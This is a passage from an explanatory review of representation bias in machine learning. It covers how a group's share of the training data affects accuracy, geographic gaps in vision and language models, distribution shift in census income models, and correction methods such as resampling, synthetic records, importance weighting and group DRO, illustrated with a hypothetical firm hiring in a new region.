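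Whether the new model is an improvement depends on what the firm wants and whether the difference is real. If managers created the difference by underrating women, the extra records only train the model to repeat their mistake. If the difference is real, the model makes fewer errors about women but treats qualified women worse than qualified men.

The same thing happened in reverse, when Zhioua and Binkytė kept 100 women and added men. They report similar patterns in their other datasets, including the income data that Ceccon and colleagues used. But when Ceccon and colleagues removed all the women, the gap widened. Differences in design could explain this. Zhioua and Binkytė's models could use sex as a feature and were trained on at most 200 records in this experiment, always including at least two women. Ceccon and colleagues left sex out of the features and used far more records. The result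 for unmarried people shows that a group's presence can widen a gap in a large dataset too, but neither study supports a general rule that it will.

### Varying a group's share in eleven steps

Alloula and colleagues looked for a way to predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. They first trained neural networks on random samples of chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. They then gave each network a second round of training, called *fine-tuning*, in which they varied one group's share of the records from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The total number of records stayed the same, unlike in Ceccon and colleagues' tests, where removing women from the X-ray data also removed nearly half of it.

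For each group, a fitted straight line shows how balanced accuracy changed as the group's share of the training data rose. A slope of 0.10 means accuracy is about 10 percentage points higher at a share of 100% than at zero. Individual slopes ranged from 0, for age in chest X-rays, to 0.14. The skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

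The next table shows some of the slopes, averaged over the two groups in each comparison. Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network in one version and changed only its last layer, which makes the final decision, in the other.

| Data | Attribute | Whole network | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
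| Skin lesions | Sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Online comments | Mentions gender | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| Online comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |

None of three common explanations predicted the slopes in every dataset: how rare the group was in the first round of training, how badly the first model did on it, and how unevenly its outcomes were divided. For example, X-rays of patients with support devices made up less than a quarter of the data but gained almost nothing from a larger share. The last two explanations did predict the slopes well for online comments.

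### The latent separation hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a *latent representation*, and its last layer uses that list to make a decision. Alloula and colleagues propose the *latent separation hypothesis*, which is that a group's share of the training data matters more when the network represents the two groups differently, even among cases with the same outcome.

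One example is a network that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Some digits are red and others green, but colour doesn't affect the answer, and the network represents red and green digits almost identically. Fine-tuning it on only one colour does little harm. Its representations of the digits 0 to 4 and of 5 to 9 are more distinct. Learning that 3 is odd doesn't help it much to recognise that 7 is odd, so accuracy on either set falls sharply when the network gets few examples from that set.

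Their theorem covers two models that share the same representation and differ only in the last layer, because their fine-tuning data had different group shares. For any group:

change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Here ε is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the groups' representations, among cases with the same outcome. Accuracy means balanced accuracy, and both models are tested on the same population. If ε is 0.03 and the models' overall accuracy differs by 0.01, their accuracy on the group differs by at most 0.07.

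The proof adds three differences to get the limit. Because the groups' representations are so similar, the first model's accuracy on the group is within ε of its overall accuracy. The two models' overall accuracies differ by a known amount, and the second model's accuracy on the group is also within ε of its own overall accuracy.

The theorem guarantees that a group's share matters little when separation is small, but not that it matters a lot when separation is large. It also assumes a fixed representation, which is unrealistic for models trained in full. Alloula and colleagues therefore tested the hypothesis by experiment and found that separation and sensitivity rose together, whether they fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, but their exact size is uncertain because each dataset supplied only five to eleven attributes.

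Separation is hard to measure. Alloula and colleagues averaged the distances for each number in the representation, which can give a smaller distance than the theorem requires because two groups can match on every number separately and still differ in how the numbers combine. Small samples make groups look more different than they are. In the skin lesion data, even randomly chosen groups had a distance above 0.25, which makes the theorem's limit at least 0.5 and therefore almost useless.

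They also tried to show that separation causes the sensitivity. During the first round of training on X-rays, they added a penalty for representing front and side views differently. Average separation fell by about 13%, and the average slope fell from 0.010 to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. A weaker model's accuracy may drop less when the training data changes, so this result only modestly supports the hypothesis.

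### Using separation to plan data collection

Developers should therefore measure separation before paying for new data, balance the attributes with the greatest separation, and spend the rest of the budget on better or more records in general. Alloula and colleagues tried this with two chest X-ray foundation models (large general-purpose models that other developers can adapt). Separation was greatest for attributes of the imaging, such as the view. Balancing these raised the groups' average accuracy by about 3 percentage points compared with leaving one group out of fine-tuning, while balancing sex or race made little difference. The researchers advise against using the method to calculate exact target shares.

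A firm with no southern records couldn't follow this advice until it knew how some southerners had performed, because the measure compares people with the same outcome. The main experiments also started from networks already trained on every group, so a group with a 0% share was not completely absent from training. When Alloula and colleagues trained networks from scratch, the effect of group share on loss was roughly ten times as large as when they changed only the last layer.

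Measuring separation also doesn't identify the best mix. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, tested 343 mixes of four groups on each of four datasets. In one dataset, the groups were water birds and land birds, each photographed against water or land. Many unequal mixes did at least as well as equal shares. In their theoretical model, equal shares gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the groups, and a tenth of the mixes they tried exceeded 91.8%.

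Pan and colleagues also derived a rule for choosing which group to add next. It estimates how clearly each attribute shows in the model's features, then calculates which small change in the mix would raise average accuracy fastest. From three unequal starting points, following the rule improved accuracy faster than moving directly towards equal shares. However, they chose those starting points because the theory predicted a large advantage. Their groups are also defined partly by the outcome, so changing the mix can change how well the background predicts the kind of bird, whereas adding more women to personnel records need not have a comparable effect.

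### Conflicting results on skin lesions

Two recent studies varied the shares of men and women in skin lesion data and reached different conclusions. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) found no statistically significant effect of the sex ratio on logistic regression or a neural network, although the network's performance differed between men and women.

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained neural networks on seven mixes of 3,528 images, ranging from all men to all women. When most or all of the images came from men, the standard model was clearly better at diagnosing men. When 75% or 95% came from women, it did about equally well for both sexes. It was better at diagnosing women only when no images came from men, and that gap was smaller. They trained five models for each mix and did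 no significance tests, so the asymmetry needs confirmation.

Raumanns and colleagues suggest that dataset size explains why an earlier study by Sies and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes. That study examined a commercial classifier developed with over 150,000 images, mostly from men. In Raumanns and colleagues' mix with 5% women, the model had about 176 images of women, whereas the same share of 150,000 images would be 7,500. This explanation is consistent with the scaling law, in which error depends on the number of records from a group. It also fits Alloula and colleagues' finding that group shares mattered slightly more when fine-tuning sets were smaller. But the commercial classifier may have differed in other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation by changing only the size of the dataset.

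Age followed a different pattern. The models were generally most accurate for patients aged 50 or under, even when these patients made up only 5% of the training data and patients over 80 made up 35%. Raumanns and colleagues think wrinkles and other changes in older skin obscure the signs of disease. If so, adding images of older patients would help less than using better images or more information about each patient.

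### Small test samples and a fixed setting

Some of the apparent null results are too uncertain to count as evidence that a group's absence does no harm. The credit data in Ceccon and colleagues' study cover about 1,000 loan applicants, with a tenth set aside for testing. About 19 of those 100 people were 25 or younger, and about 11 of the 19 were good credit risks. Changing the decision for one of those 11 would move the group's true positive rate by 9 percentage points. With the full training data, the average gap was 0.07 and its standard deviation between runs was 0.13. The test could easily have missed a moderate effect of removing young applicants. Results were more precise for the chest X-ray and census income data, the two datasets in which removal had a significant effect.

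Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend that developers with few good records from a disadvantaged group use those records first to test the model, since adding them to the training data may bring little benefit.

Removing a group from a single dataset also leaves the rest of the setting unchanged. The men who remain in the census income data answered the same questions as the women who were removed, in the same country and year. But a firm with no southern records lacks data on southern employers, qualifications and managers as well as southern people. The closest equivalent in Alloula and colleagues' experiments was the source of the skin images, which had the steepest average slope of any attribute. Small effects of sex or age within one dataset are therefore weak evidence that a model will work in a region missing from its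 training data.

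## Tests of models in regions they were not trained on

Researchers measure how well a model works in a new region by training it in one place and testing it in another, so any difference between the two places can affect the result. An employer faces the same combination of differences when it expands into a new region or buys a hiring tool developed abroad.

### Object recognition across countries

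Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, examined ImageNet and Open Images, two free photograph collections that developers in poorer countries might use. A large share of ImageNet's photographs came from the United States. Open Images has about 9 million photographs, and the researchers could identify the country for about 2 million. Of those, the United States supplied 32%, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. China and India together supplied about 3%.

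They then asked people in Hyderabad to find web pictures that matched labels such as "bridegroom" and came from a community they identified with. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled the bridegrooms as chain mail. They also collected web photographs from 15 countries and recorded the probability that a classifier trained on Open Images gave to the correct label. This probability was high for most American bridegrooms but varied widely for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. For some other labels, the results were similar across countries.

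These results don't give an error rate for any country. Shankar and colleagues also used another classifier to select the photographs from each country, which probably left out some of the hardest pictures to recognise, so the true gap may be larger than the one they saw.

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues measured the accuracy of six object-recognition systems on photographs from Dollar Street, a collection from 264 homes in 54 countries that also gives each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. Five of the systems were commercial, from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and the sixth was a model trained only on public data. The test covered 20,455 photographs in 117 categories, mostly household items. A system got a photograph right if human judges accepted any of its top five labels.

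All six systems did worse on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes under $50 a month than for those with incomes over $3,500. The systems were also about 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on photographs from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

Poorer homes are concentrated in certain countries, so the difference in accuracy by income could have been a difference by country. DeVries and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on India alone, which had the most photographs (2,221). Accuracy still tended to rise with income. Country and income both seem to matter, although each income band in the Indian analysis had only about 200 photographs.

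Objects with the same name often looked different from place to place. All six systems labelled a picture of soap in a Nepalese home as food. DeVries and colleagues also blame the use of English web searches to build most image collections. A search for the Hindi word for "wedding" returns very different pictures from a search for the English word.

### What made the photographs harder

Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, looked for visual differences that could explain these errors. Annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical pictures of the same kind of object, and marked which of 16 possible differences, such as colour, pose, shape and lighting, applied. They marked texture as a difference in 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes and 2.0%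 of those from high-income homes.

The researchers then checked which differences were most common among the errors of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP's accuracy was 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. Among photographs from low-income homes, texture differences were 170% more common in CLIP's errors than overall. Dark lighting and partly hidden objects were also associated with errors. Models with other designs had similar weaknesses.

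If unfamiliar texture causes some of the errors, a model trained to rely less on texture should make fewer of them. On photographs from low-income households marked for unusual texture, such a model was right 29.3% of the time, compared with 25.2% for a standard model. This supports the explanation, but the gain is small. Gustafson and colleagues also chose the typical pictures mainly by taking the ones an existing model recognised most confidently, so an "unusual" texture may just be one that such models haven't learned.

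Image resolution, another possible explanation, had almost no correlation with accuracy. The number of training images of an object was only weakly correlated with accuracy on that object. This doesn't rule out representation bias, because a training set can contain thousands of sofas but hardly any from low-income homes in Africa.

Labels could also mean different things in different places. In Dollar Street, a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a pot that keeps food cool. The annotators disputed 18.1% of the labels, so Gustafson and colleagues showed those photographs to new annotators in several countries. Annotators from the photograph's own region rejected the label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those from elsewhere. If the labels had reflected local usage, local annotators should have accepted them more often. But the check also suggests that some labels would puzzle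 people anywhere. If these are more common in photographs of poor homes, they exaggerate the models' accuracy gap.

### Whether newer models have closed the gaps

Newer models still have these gaps, although the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Their training data is still geographically uneven. Among English-captioned pictures of 20 common things in three large web collections, 48% come from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and 3.8% come from all of Africa.

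*STAMP* (2026) proposes a way to predict how accurate a vision model will be on unfamiliar data, and includes a test on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. The models that did best by its measure were more accurate for every income group, by roughly the same proportion in each. Such an improvement can widen the gap between groups. For example, if accuracy rises by a fifth, from 50% to 60% for poor homes and from 60% to 72% for rich ones, the gap grows from 10 points to 12.

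A language model can do badly in a country because it handles the language poorly or because it lacks knowledge of the place. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes with more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries, drawn largely from school, professional and licensing exams. Each question has an English translation. Some questions concern widely documented facts about a region, such as major historical events, while others concern local knowledge that English reference works rarely cover, such as traditional instruments or local historical figures.

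The table shows accuracy for some of the models. Gemma and Llama are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Model | Widely documented facts, original language | Local knowledge, original language | Local knowledge, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 75.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1% | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 67.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 80.0% | 57.0% | 51.0% |
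| Llama 3.1-8B | 38.4% | 29.5% | 35.4% |

The commercial models were on average 14.5 percentage points less accurate on local knowledge than on widely documented facts. Poor command of the languages is unlikely to be the main reason, since these models did even worse on local knowledge in English. Language was clearly a problem for the small Llama model, whose accuracy on questions with answers that don't depend on place, such as mathematics, rose from 37.5% in the original languages to 53.8% in English.

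Another type of question is about facts that vary by country, such as the voting age or the requirements for a professional licence. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 77.7% of these correctly in the original language and 69.7% in English, possibly because the English versions give fewer clues about the country. A recruiter who asks a model about a foreign qualification in English could have the same problem.

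These comparisons have some weaknesses. GPT-5.5 translated the questions and sorted them into types, and human reviewers agreed with its sorting 76% of the time. Translation may have lost some local terms, and questions about local knowledge may be harder for people too. The models tested are also no longer the newest.

*MultiGlobeQA* (2026), which asks models questions about places, grouped regions by income and found smaller and less consistent gaps. In its first setting, eight of nine models were more accurate on high-income regions than on low-income ones, by up to 5.8 percentage points. When models retrieved facts from a database, four did better on high-income regions and five on low-income ones. When they received reference passages, all nine did worst on low-income regions. But the passages for high-income regions were typically 1.4 times as long, so the models may have had less evidence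 about low-income regions.

*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) compares models by the country of their developers. American models did 13.6% better on American planning questions than on Chinese ones, while Chinese models did only 1.7% better on Chinese questions than on American ones. The paper concludes that training data is the main reason. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only seven models, which may differ in many ways besides their training data.

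Differences in scores between countries can also come from the questions themselves. *EuraGovExam* (2026) tests models on images of real civil service exams. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.1% on Taiwan's exams and 31.3% on Japan's. Across 28 models, average accuracy was 57% for Taiwan, 52% for the European Union, 42% for South Korea, 38% for India and 35% for Japan. Japanese text is plentiful online, so a lack of training data probably doesn't explain Japan's last place. Its exams may be harder, or harder to read from an image.

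### How much accuracy income models lose between places

A hiring model's inputs usually resemble census records of education, occupation and working hours more than they resemble photographs. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced Folktables, a widely used resource for testing models on such records. Folktables covers five prediction tasks, including income and employment, in all 50 states and Puerto Rico. Its data come from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year.

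"Retiring Adult" introduced Folktables to replace UCI Adult, a 1994 census dataset that more than 300 fairness papers had used. Models trained on UCI Adult predict who earns over $50,000. A standard model was right for 92.7% of women and 85% of people overall, largely because so few women earned that much that it could predict a lower income for almost any woman and usually be right.

Ding and colleagues trained a model to predict income in one state and tested it in the other 49. Its accuracy could rise or fall, and they call the results unpredictable. They found the same when predicting employment.

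Later benchmarks give more exact figures. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) trained models on several US regions and tested them on others. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models in one place and tested them in another. They also estimated how much of each drop in performance came from a relationship shift, using Cai and colleagues' method of comparing a model's errors on kinds of people found in both places. The first three rows below come from Gardner and colleagues and the rest from Liu and colleagues.

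| Prediction | Trained in | Tested in | Loss of accuracy (points) | Part due to relationship shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Several US regions | Other US regions | 1.3 | Not estimated |
| Receives food stamps | Several US regions | Other US regions | 2.4 | Not estimated |
| Voted for president | Several US regions | Other US regions | 2.6 | Not estimated |
| Still at last year's address | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
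| High income | California | South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| High income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Has public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |

The losses differ so much partly because of how the researchers chose the places. Gardner and colleagues' models were trained on several regions, which probably helped them in a new one. Liu and colleagues trained on a single state and chose pairs of places with marked differences, so their figures are better read as examples of what can go wrong than as typical losses.

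Among 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a relationship shift was the main cause in at least 80% of pairs. Liu and colleagues think this is because census records leave out economic and political conditions that affect incomes. A graduate who works 40 hours a week in California may earn much more than one with the same recorded details in Puerto Rico. Adding more Californian records can't correct this, as the theory of learning from different domains predicts.

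The Puerto Rico result also shows that an accuracy figure means little on its own. The Californian model classified 71.4% of people there correctly. But in the 2019 survey, only 12% of Puerto Rican workers earned more than $50,000, compared with 44% in California. If the share was similar in Liu and colleagues' data, predicting that everyone earned $50,000 or less would have been correct about 88% of the time.

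Models' performance fell much less when they were moved between demographic groups than when they were moved between places. In five standard datasets, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. It did only slightly worse on the smallest group than a model trained on that group. This helps explain why removing a group from a dataset often has little effect. Within one dataset, features such as education seem to predict the outcome in much the same way for each group, but the relationship between features and outcome often changes from place to place.

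### How fairness gaps change between places

Fairness gaps also changed unpredictably when Ding and colleagues tested models trained on one state's data in other states. They adjusted each model to have no demographic parity gap by race in its training state, but the gap could return elsewhere. The adjustment lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others.

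Gaps were more stable over time than between places. A national model trained on 2014 data lost some accuracy by 2018, but its demographic parity gap barely changed. This stability may not hold for smaller areas. Chen and colleagues found that the gap could grow when they trained a model on one state's 2014 data and reused it there in 2018.

Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, trained a separate income model on records from each state and Puerto Rico, then tested each model in the other 50 places. They measured gaps in true and false positive rates between white people and two other groups, Black people and everyone else. These gaps were typically larger than those of a national model trained without data from the place being tested.

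The national model was trained on data that was both far larger and more varied, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped. Montana's records included only about 20 Black people, while the national data included records from states with large Black populations. Training the national model on a sample no larger than Montana's would make the comparison fairer.

The model trained in Puerto Rico had a small gap in true positive rates, but only because it missed almost all the high earners in every group.

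Fairness corrections narrowed the typical gap in other states, but even with a corrected national model, the gap between white and Black people remained unusually large in some states, including Missouri, Montana and Indiana. Taturyan and colleagues found a similar problem with two standard corrections for equal opportunity. When they applied the corrected California models to other states, the overall true positive rate exceeded its target in every state.

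Ghodsi and colleagues suggest that a model will be fairer in places whose features resemble those in its training data. Their results only partly support this. North Carolina's features were the closest to those of other states overall, Idaho's were in the middle and Massachusetts's the furthest away. But the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates was 0.35 for North Carolina, 0.17 for Idaho and 0.30 for Massachusetts. An employer therefore can't be sure that a model will be fair in a new region just because the applicants there have similar features to those in the training data.

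More data doesn't necessarily narrow the gaps. Ding and colleagues compared two models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, one trained on about 50,000 records from 1994 and the other on 1.6 million from 2018. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 percentage points in the older data and 14.8 in the newer. The comparison isn't exact, because $50,000 was a much higher income in 1994.

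### Telling the causes apart

Losses in accuracy of similar size can have different causes. Liu and colleagues created an artificial shift within California by training a model on mostly young people and testing it on mostly older ones. Accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points, slightly more than when a model trained in California was tested in Puerto Rico. They estimated that none of this loss came from a relationship shift, compared with 89% of the loss in Puerto Rico.

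Medical models can also learn details that merely identify a hospital. Gustafson and colleagues mention models for diagnosing COVID-19 that relied on the font a hospital used on its images. Such a model could fail at another hospital even if the patients were alike.

A useful check is to train a second model on records from the new region and compare both models there. Suppose a northern firm's model is wrong about 35% of southern applicants. If a model trained on southern records is wrong about 33%, southern applicants' performance is hard to predict from these features, and the northern training data is not the main problem. If the southern model is wrong about only 10%, the northern model lacks patterns that it could learn from southern records.

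Liu and colleagues express this comparison as *relative regret*. They divide the imported model's error rate by the lowest error rate that a model of the same type could achieve in the new place, then subtract one. If we use the southern model's error rate as an estimate of that lowest rate, the regret is 0.35/0.33 − 1, or about 6%, in the first case and 0.35/0.10 − 1, or 250%, in the second.

The local model narrows down the cause but doesn't settle it:

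| Cause of the errors | Error of a model trained locally | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Some kinds of people were missing from the old data | Much lower | Errors are concentrated among CVs that were rare in the old region |
| Features mean something different | Much lower | The two models disagree about the same CVs |
| The outcome is harder to predict | About the same | Better features reduce the error |
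| People record outcomes differently | Higher or lower | The same assessors judge cases from both regions |

Liu and colleagues train one model on data from each of two places, giving most weight to the kinds of people who are common in both, and automatically search for the groups where the models' predictions differ most. For California and Puerto Rico, one such group was college-educated women over 30 who worked roughly full time in fields such as management, finance, law or education. A developer with a small budget could start by collecting records from that group.

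They tried this by adding 250 Puerto Rican records to 20,000 Californian ones. They chose the 250 either at random or from the group where the models disagreed, and conclude that even a small amount of data from the new place can be very useful. For photographs, such data could come from *GeoDE* (2023), a collection with roughly equal numbers of pictures from six world regions.

Adding a new feature can sometimes help even more. When Liu and colleagues added each person's English ability to the Californian model's inputs, its accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, without any Puerto Rican training records. The drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of what looked like a relationship shift was therefore due to information missing from the records. An employer would need to be careful with this feature, because English ability can be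 a proxy for ethnicity or national origin.

A local model is a good comparison for an imported one only if it was trained on enough data. Ghodsi and colleagues had 197,193 usable records from California but only 3,154 from Wyoming. A model trained on few local records may do badly because of variance, making the imported model look better than it is. Training both models on the same number of records makes the comparison fairer, and repeating the comparison with larger samples shows whether the local model is still improving.

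Label bias in the new region can also distort the comparison. If southern managers underrate women, the northern model may treat southern women more fairly than the local model does and still appear to make more mistakes. To check for this bias, the firm could ask the same assessors to judge samples of work from both regions without telling them where each sample came from.

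## Methods of correction and the tests of them

A developer who finds that a model fails a group can change the data (pre-processing), the training (in-processing), or how the organisation uses the model's scores (post-processing). *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) sorts correction methods into these three kinds. Researchers designed many of the methods to narrow gaps between groups already in a dataset. Making a model work for people whom the dataset leaves out is a different problem, and a method that solves one may do nothing for the other.

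### Collecting the missing records

Targeted collection means gathering new records from the groups or places that the data lack. After an audit showed that commercial face analysis programs were less accurate for some groups, companies collected more pictures of those groups. Rolf and colleagues note that this often raised the programs' overall accuracy too. They also cite research in which developers repeatedly collected data from whichever group had the lowest accuracy, and so raised the minimum accuracy across groups.

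However, always collecting more data from the worst-off group can waste money. Alloula and colleagues found that some of the groups their models served worst gained almost nothing from a larger share of the data. A firm with 100 southern records can check for this by training one model with 25 of them and another with 50, then testing both on the other 50. If the second model is no better, 500 more records of the same kind may not help much, though so small a test would reveal only a large improvement.

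Rolf and colleagues warn that collecting new data from specific groups can also burden them with surveillance or bypass their consent.

### Resampling existing records

Resampling changes the group shares without adding any people. The developer either discards records from large groups or duplicates records from small ones. The firm in the earlier example has 1,000 records, of which 50% are for northern men, 20% for northern women, 22% for southern men and 8% for southern women. To make the four groups equal by discarding, it must keep only 80 records from each and throw away 680. To make them equal by duplicating, it must include each southern woman's record about six times. The dataset grows to 2,000 rows but still describes only 80 southern women.

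*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports that resampling and simple reweighting are competitive on common benchmarks with unequal groups. They are also quick to train and have no settings to tune.

Discarding records to balance the training data can help one subgroup but worsen predictions for others. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compared a disease classifier trained on all 58,499 real images with one trained on a class-balanced subset. It used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. Training on the subset raised the score for the worst-served subgroup from 0.17 to 0.20 but lowered the average score from 0.78 to 0.73.

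### Synthetic records

A developer can also train a generative model to produce artificial records of an under-represented group. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues argue in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) that the value of these records depends on where the generator's information comes from.

A generator trained only on the developer's own dataset can't add facts about the target population. Suppose five of the firm's 80 southern women hold a regional diploma, and all five did well in the job. A generator trained on these records may produce hundreds of diploma holders who do well. But even if only 60% of such women would do well, all the women in a group of five would succeed about 8% of the time. The synthetic records would then make a chance result look like solid evidence.

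Such records may still help a little by making a model less sensitive to individual cases. Kulynych and colleagues cite studies in which these records roughly matched or modestly outperformed simple duplication and SMOTE, an older method that creates new records by interpolating between similar existing ones.

Synthetic records can help more when the generator has learned from outside data that covers the missing group. Kulynych and colleagues describe a medical image generator that learned from external collections, including unlabelled images from the place of use. Adding its images to the training data made classifiers more consistent across groups and more accurate at new clinical sites. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) used general-purpose generators to make ultrasound images of the carotid artery for two under-represented age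 groups, people aged 44 or younger and people aged 60 or older. With both sets of images in the training data, a model predicted age better in both groups.

How much synthetic data helps also depends on the amount of real data. In the disease classifier experiment, adding 40,000 balanced synthetic images to 40,000 real ones raised the average score to 0.85 and the worst subgroup's score to 0.31. Adding the same synthetic images to only 500 real ones made the classifier worse, because differences between synthetic and real images outweighed what it could learn from the real ones. This limits the use of synthetic data to make up for a shortage of real data.

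Using synthetic images in a preliminary round of training may be safer, since the model then trains on real ones. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) tested this on chest X-rays for eight groups defined by sex and ethnicity. Performance improved for all eight groups on one dataset and for seven on another.

These successes all involve images, and an employer has a harder problem. A language model could write plausible southern CVs, but each would also need a performance rating, and the model has no information about how such people would have done at the firm. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a developer also needs real, labelled cases from the target population to find out whether the synthetic ones helped. A few hundred may be enough for this test, even when training would take thousands.

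### Importance weighting

Importance weighting leaves the records as they are and changes how much each one counts in training. If a cell has share *p* in the target population and share *s* in the sample, each of its records gets the weight

*w* = *p* / *s*

This is one divided by the cell's representation ratio. If each cell makes up a quarter of the target population, the weights for the firm's 1,000 records are as follows.

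| Cell | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern men | 500 | 0.50 | 250 |
| Northern women | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Southern men | 220 | 1.14 | 250 |
| Southern women | 80 | 3.13 | 250 |

The weighted average loss on the training records is now an unbiased estimate of the loss in the target population. The drawback is that the estimate depends heavily on a few people. Statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate, assuming that losses vary by the same amount in every cell:

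effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,503, or about 665, so weighting reduces the firm's effective sample by a third. The 80 southern women account for more than half of the sum of the squared weights. If the firm's sample had only 10 southern women and 290 southern men, each of the 10 would have a weight of 25 and the effective sample size would be about 145. With no southern women, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero.

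Rolf and colleagues prove that another mix of records of the same total size would estimate the same weighted loss more precisely, unless the weights happen to suit how much losses vary within each group. In the example, that mix is 250 records from each cell.

Weighting is most useful when one model has to compromise between groups. Suppose that southerners are 10% of the records but 40% of the target population in the earlier example, where a model must predict one number for everyone (0 is right for northerners and 1 for southerners). Ordinary training predicts 0.1, which gives an average squared error of 0.33 in the target population. With weighting, the model predicts 0.4 and the average error falls to 0.24, although the error for northerners rises.

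A very flexible model may not have to trade accuracy on the majority for accuracy on the minority. If it has enough parameters to fit every training record perfectly, the loss on each record is zero, and multiplying zero by a weight changes nothing. This may explain a finding that *DeconDTN-Toolkit* cites, in which discarding majority records lowered such models' error on the minority but giving the minority more weight did not.

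After a prevalence shift, a firm that knows the new prevalence can weight each training record by group and outcome, with the same ratios that Asiaee and Aryan use to correct scores. Weighting can't correct a relationship shift, for the same reason that more records from the old place can't.

### How weighting compares with a better sample

Rolf and colleagues compared weighting with ordinary training on their five datasets, varying the mix of two groups while keeping the total number of records fixed. Weighting made little difference to the random forests (collections of decision trees) used for the incomes of men and women and for online students with different levels of education. It increased the loss for book reviews, where the model was a form of logistic regression.

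For photographs and skin lesions, Rolf and colleagues implemented weighting by drawing the small group's images more often during training. They also tested group distributionally robust optimisation, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Both methods helped most when one group was very scarce, and helped less as the mix of groups approached the best mix. They conclude that such methods help partly by compensating for a badly composed sample, and that neither helps as much as starting with a well-composed one.

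In tests, telling the models which group each person belonged to could raise their loss on a very small group, probably because they had too few examples to learn how that group differed. A firm with only a few records from the south may therefore do better to leave region out of the features until it has more.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group. The developer looks for the model that makes the highest group loss as low as possible:

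minimise over models: max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …)

where *L*₁ is the average loss in group 1, and so on. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes the usual algorithm, which keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with higher losses as training goes on. The developer doesn't need to know the population shares, but does need to know the group of every person in the training data.

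In the example with a single prediction, group DRO predicts 0.5 regardless of the groups' shares, so both groups have a loss of 0.25. If southerners really are only 10% of the population, protecting them raises the average loss from 0.09 under ordinary training to 0.25.

The method can also give extra weight to errors that no model could avoid. Suppose southern outcomes vary unpredictably, which adds 0.5 to the southern loss whatever the model predicts. Group DRO now predicts 0.75. Compared with a prediction of 0.5, this lowers the southern loss from 0.75 to 0.56 but raises the northern loss from 0.25 to 0.56. The model becomes less accurate for northerners because southern outcomes are hard to predict, even if the sample has plenty of southerners.

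Test results vary widely. In Rolf and colleagues' image experiments, group DRO reduced group losses more than weighting did, and when one group was scarce, it sometimes reduced the overall loss too. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) trained income models on census records and tested them on people with a different mix of education levels. Accuracy in the worst group was 8% with ordinary training and 56% with group DRO.

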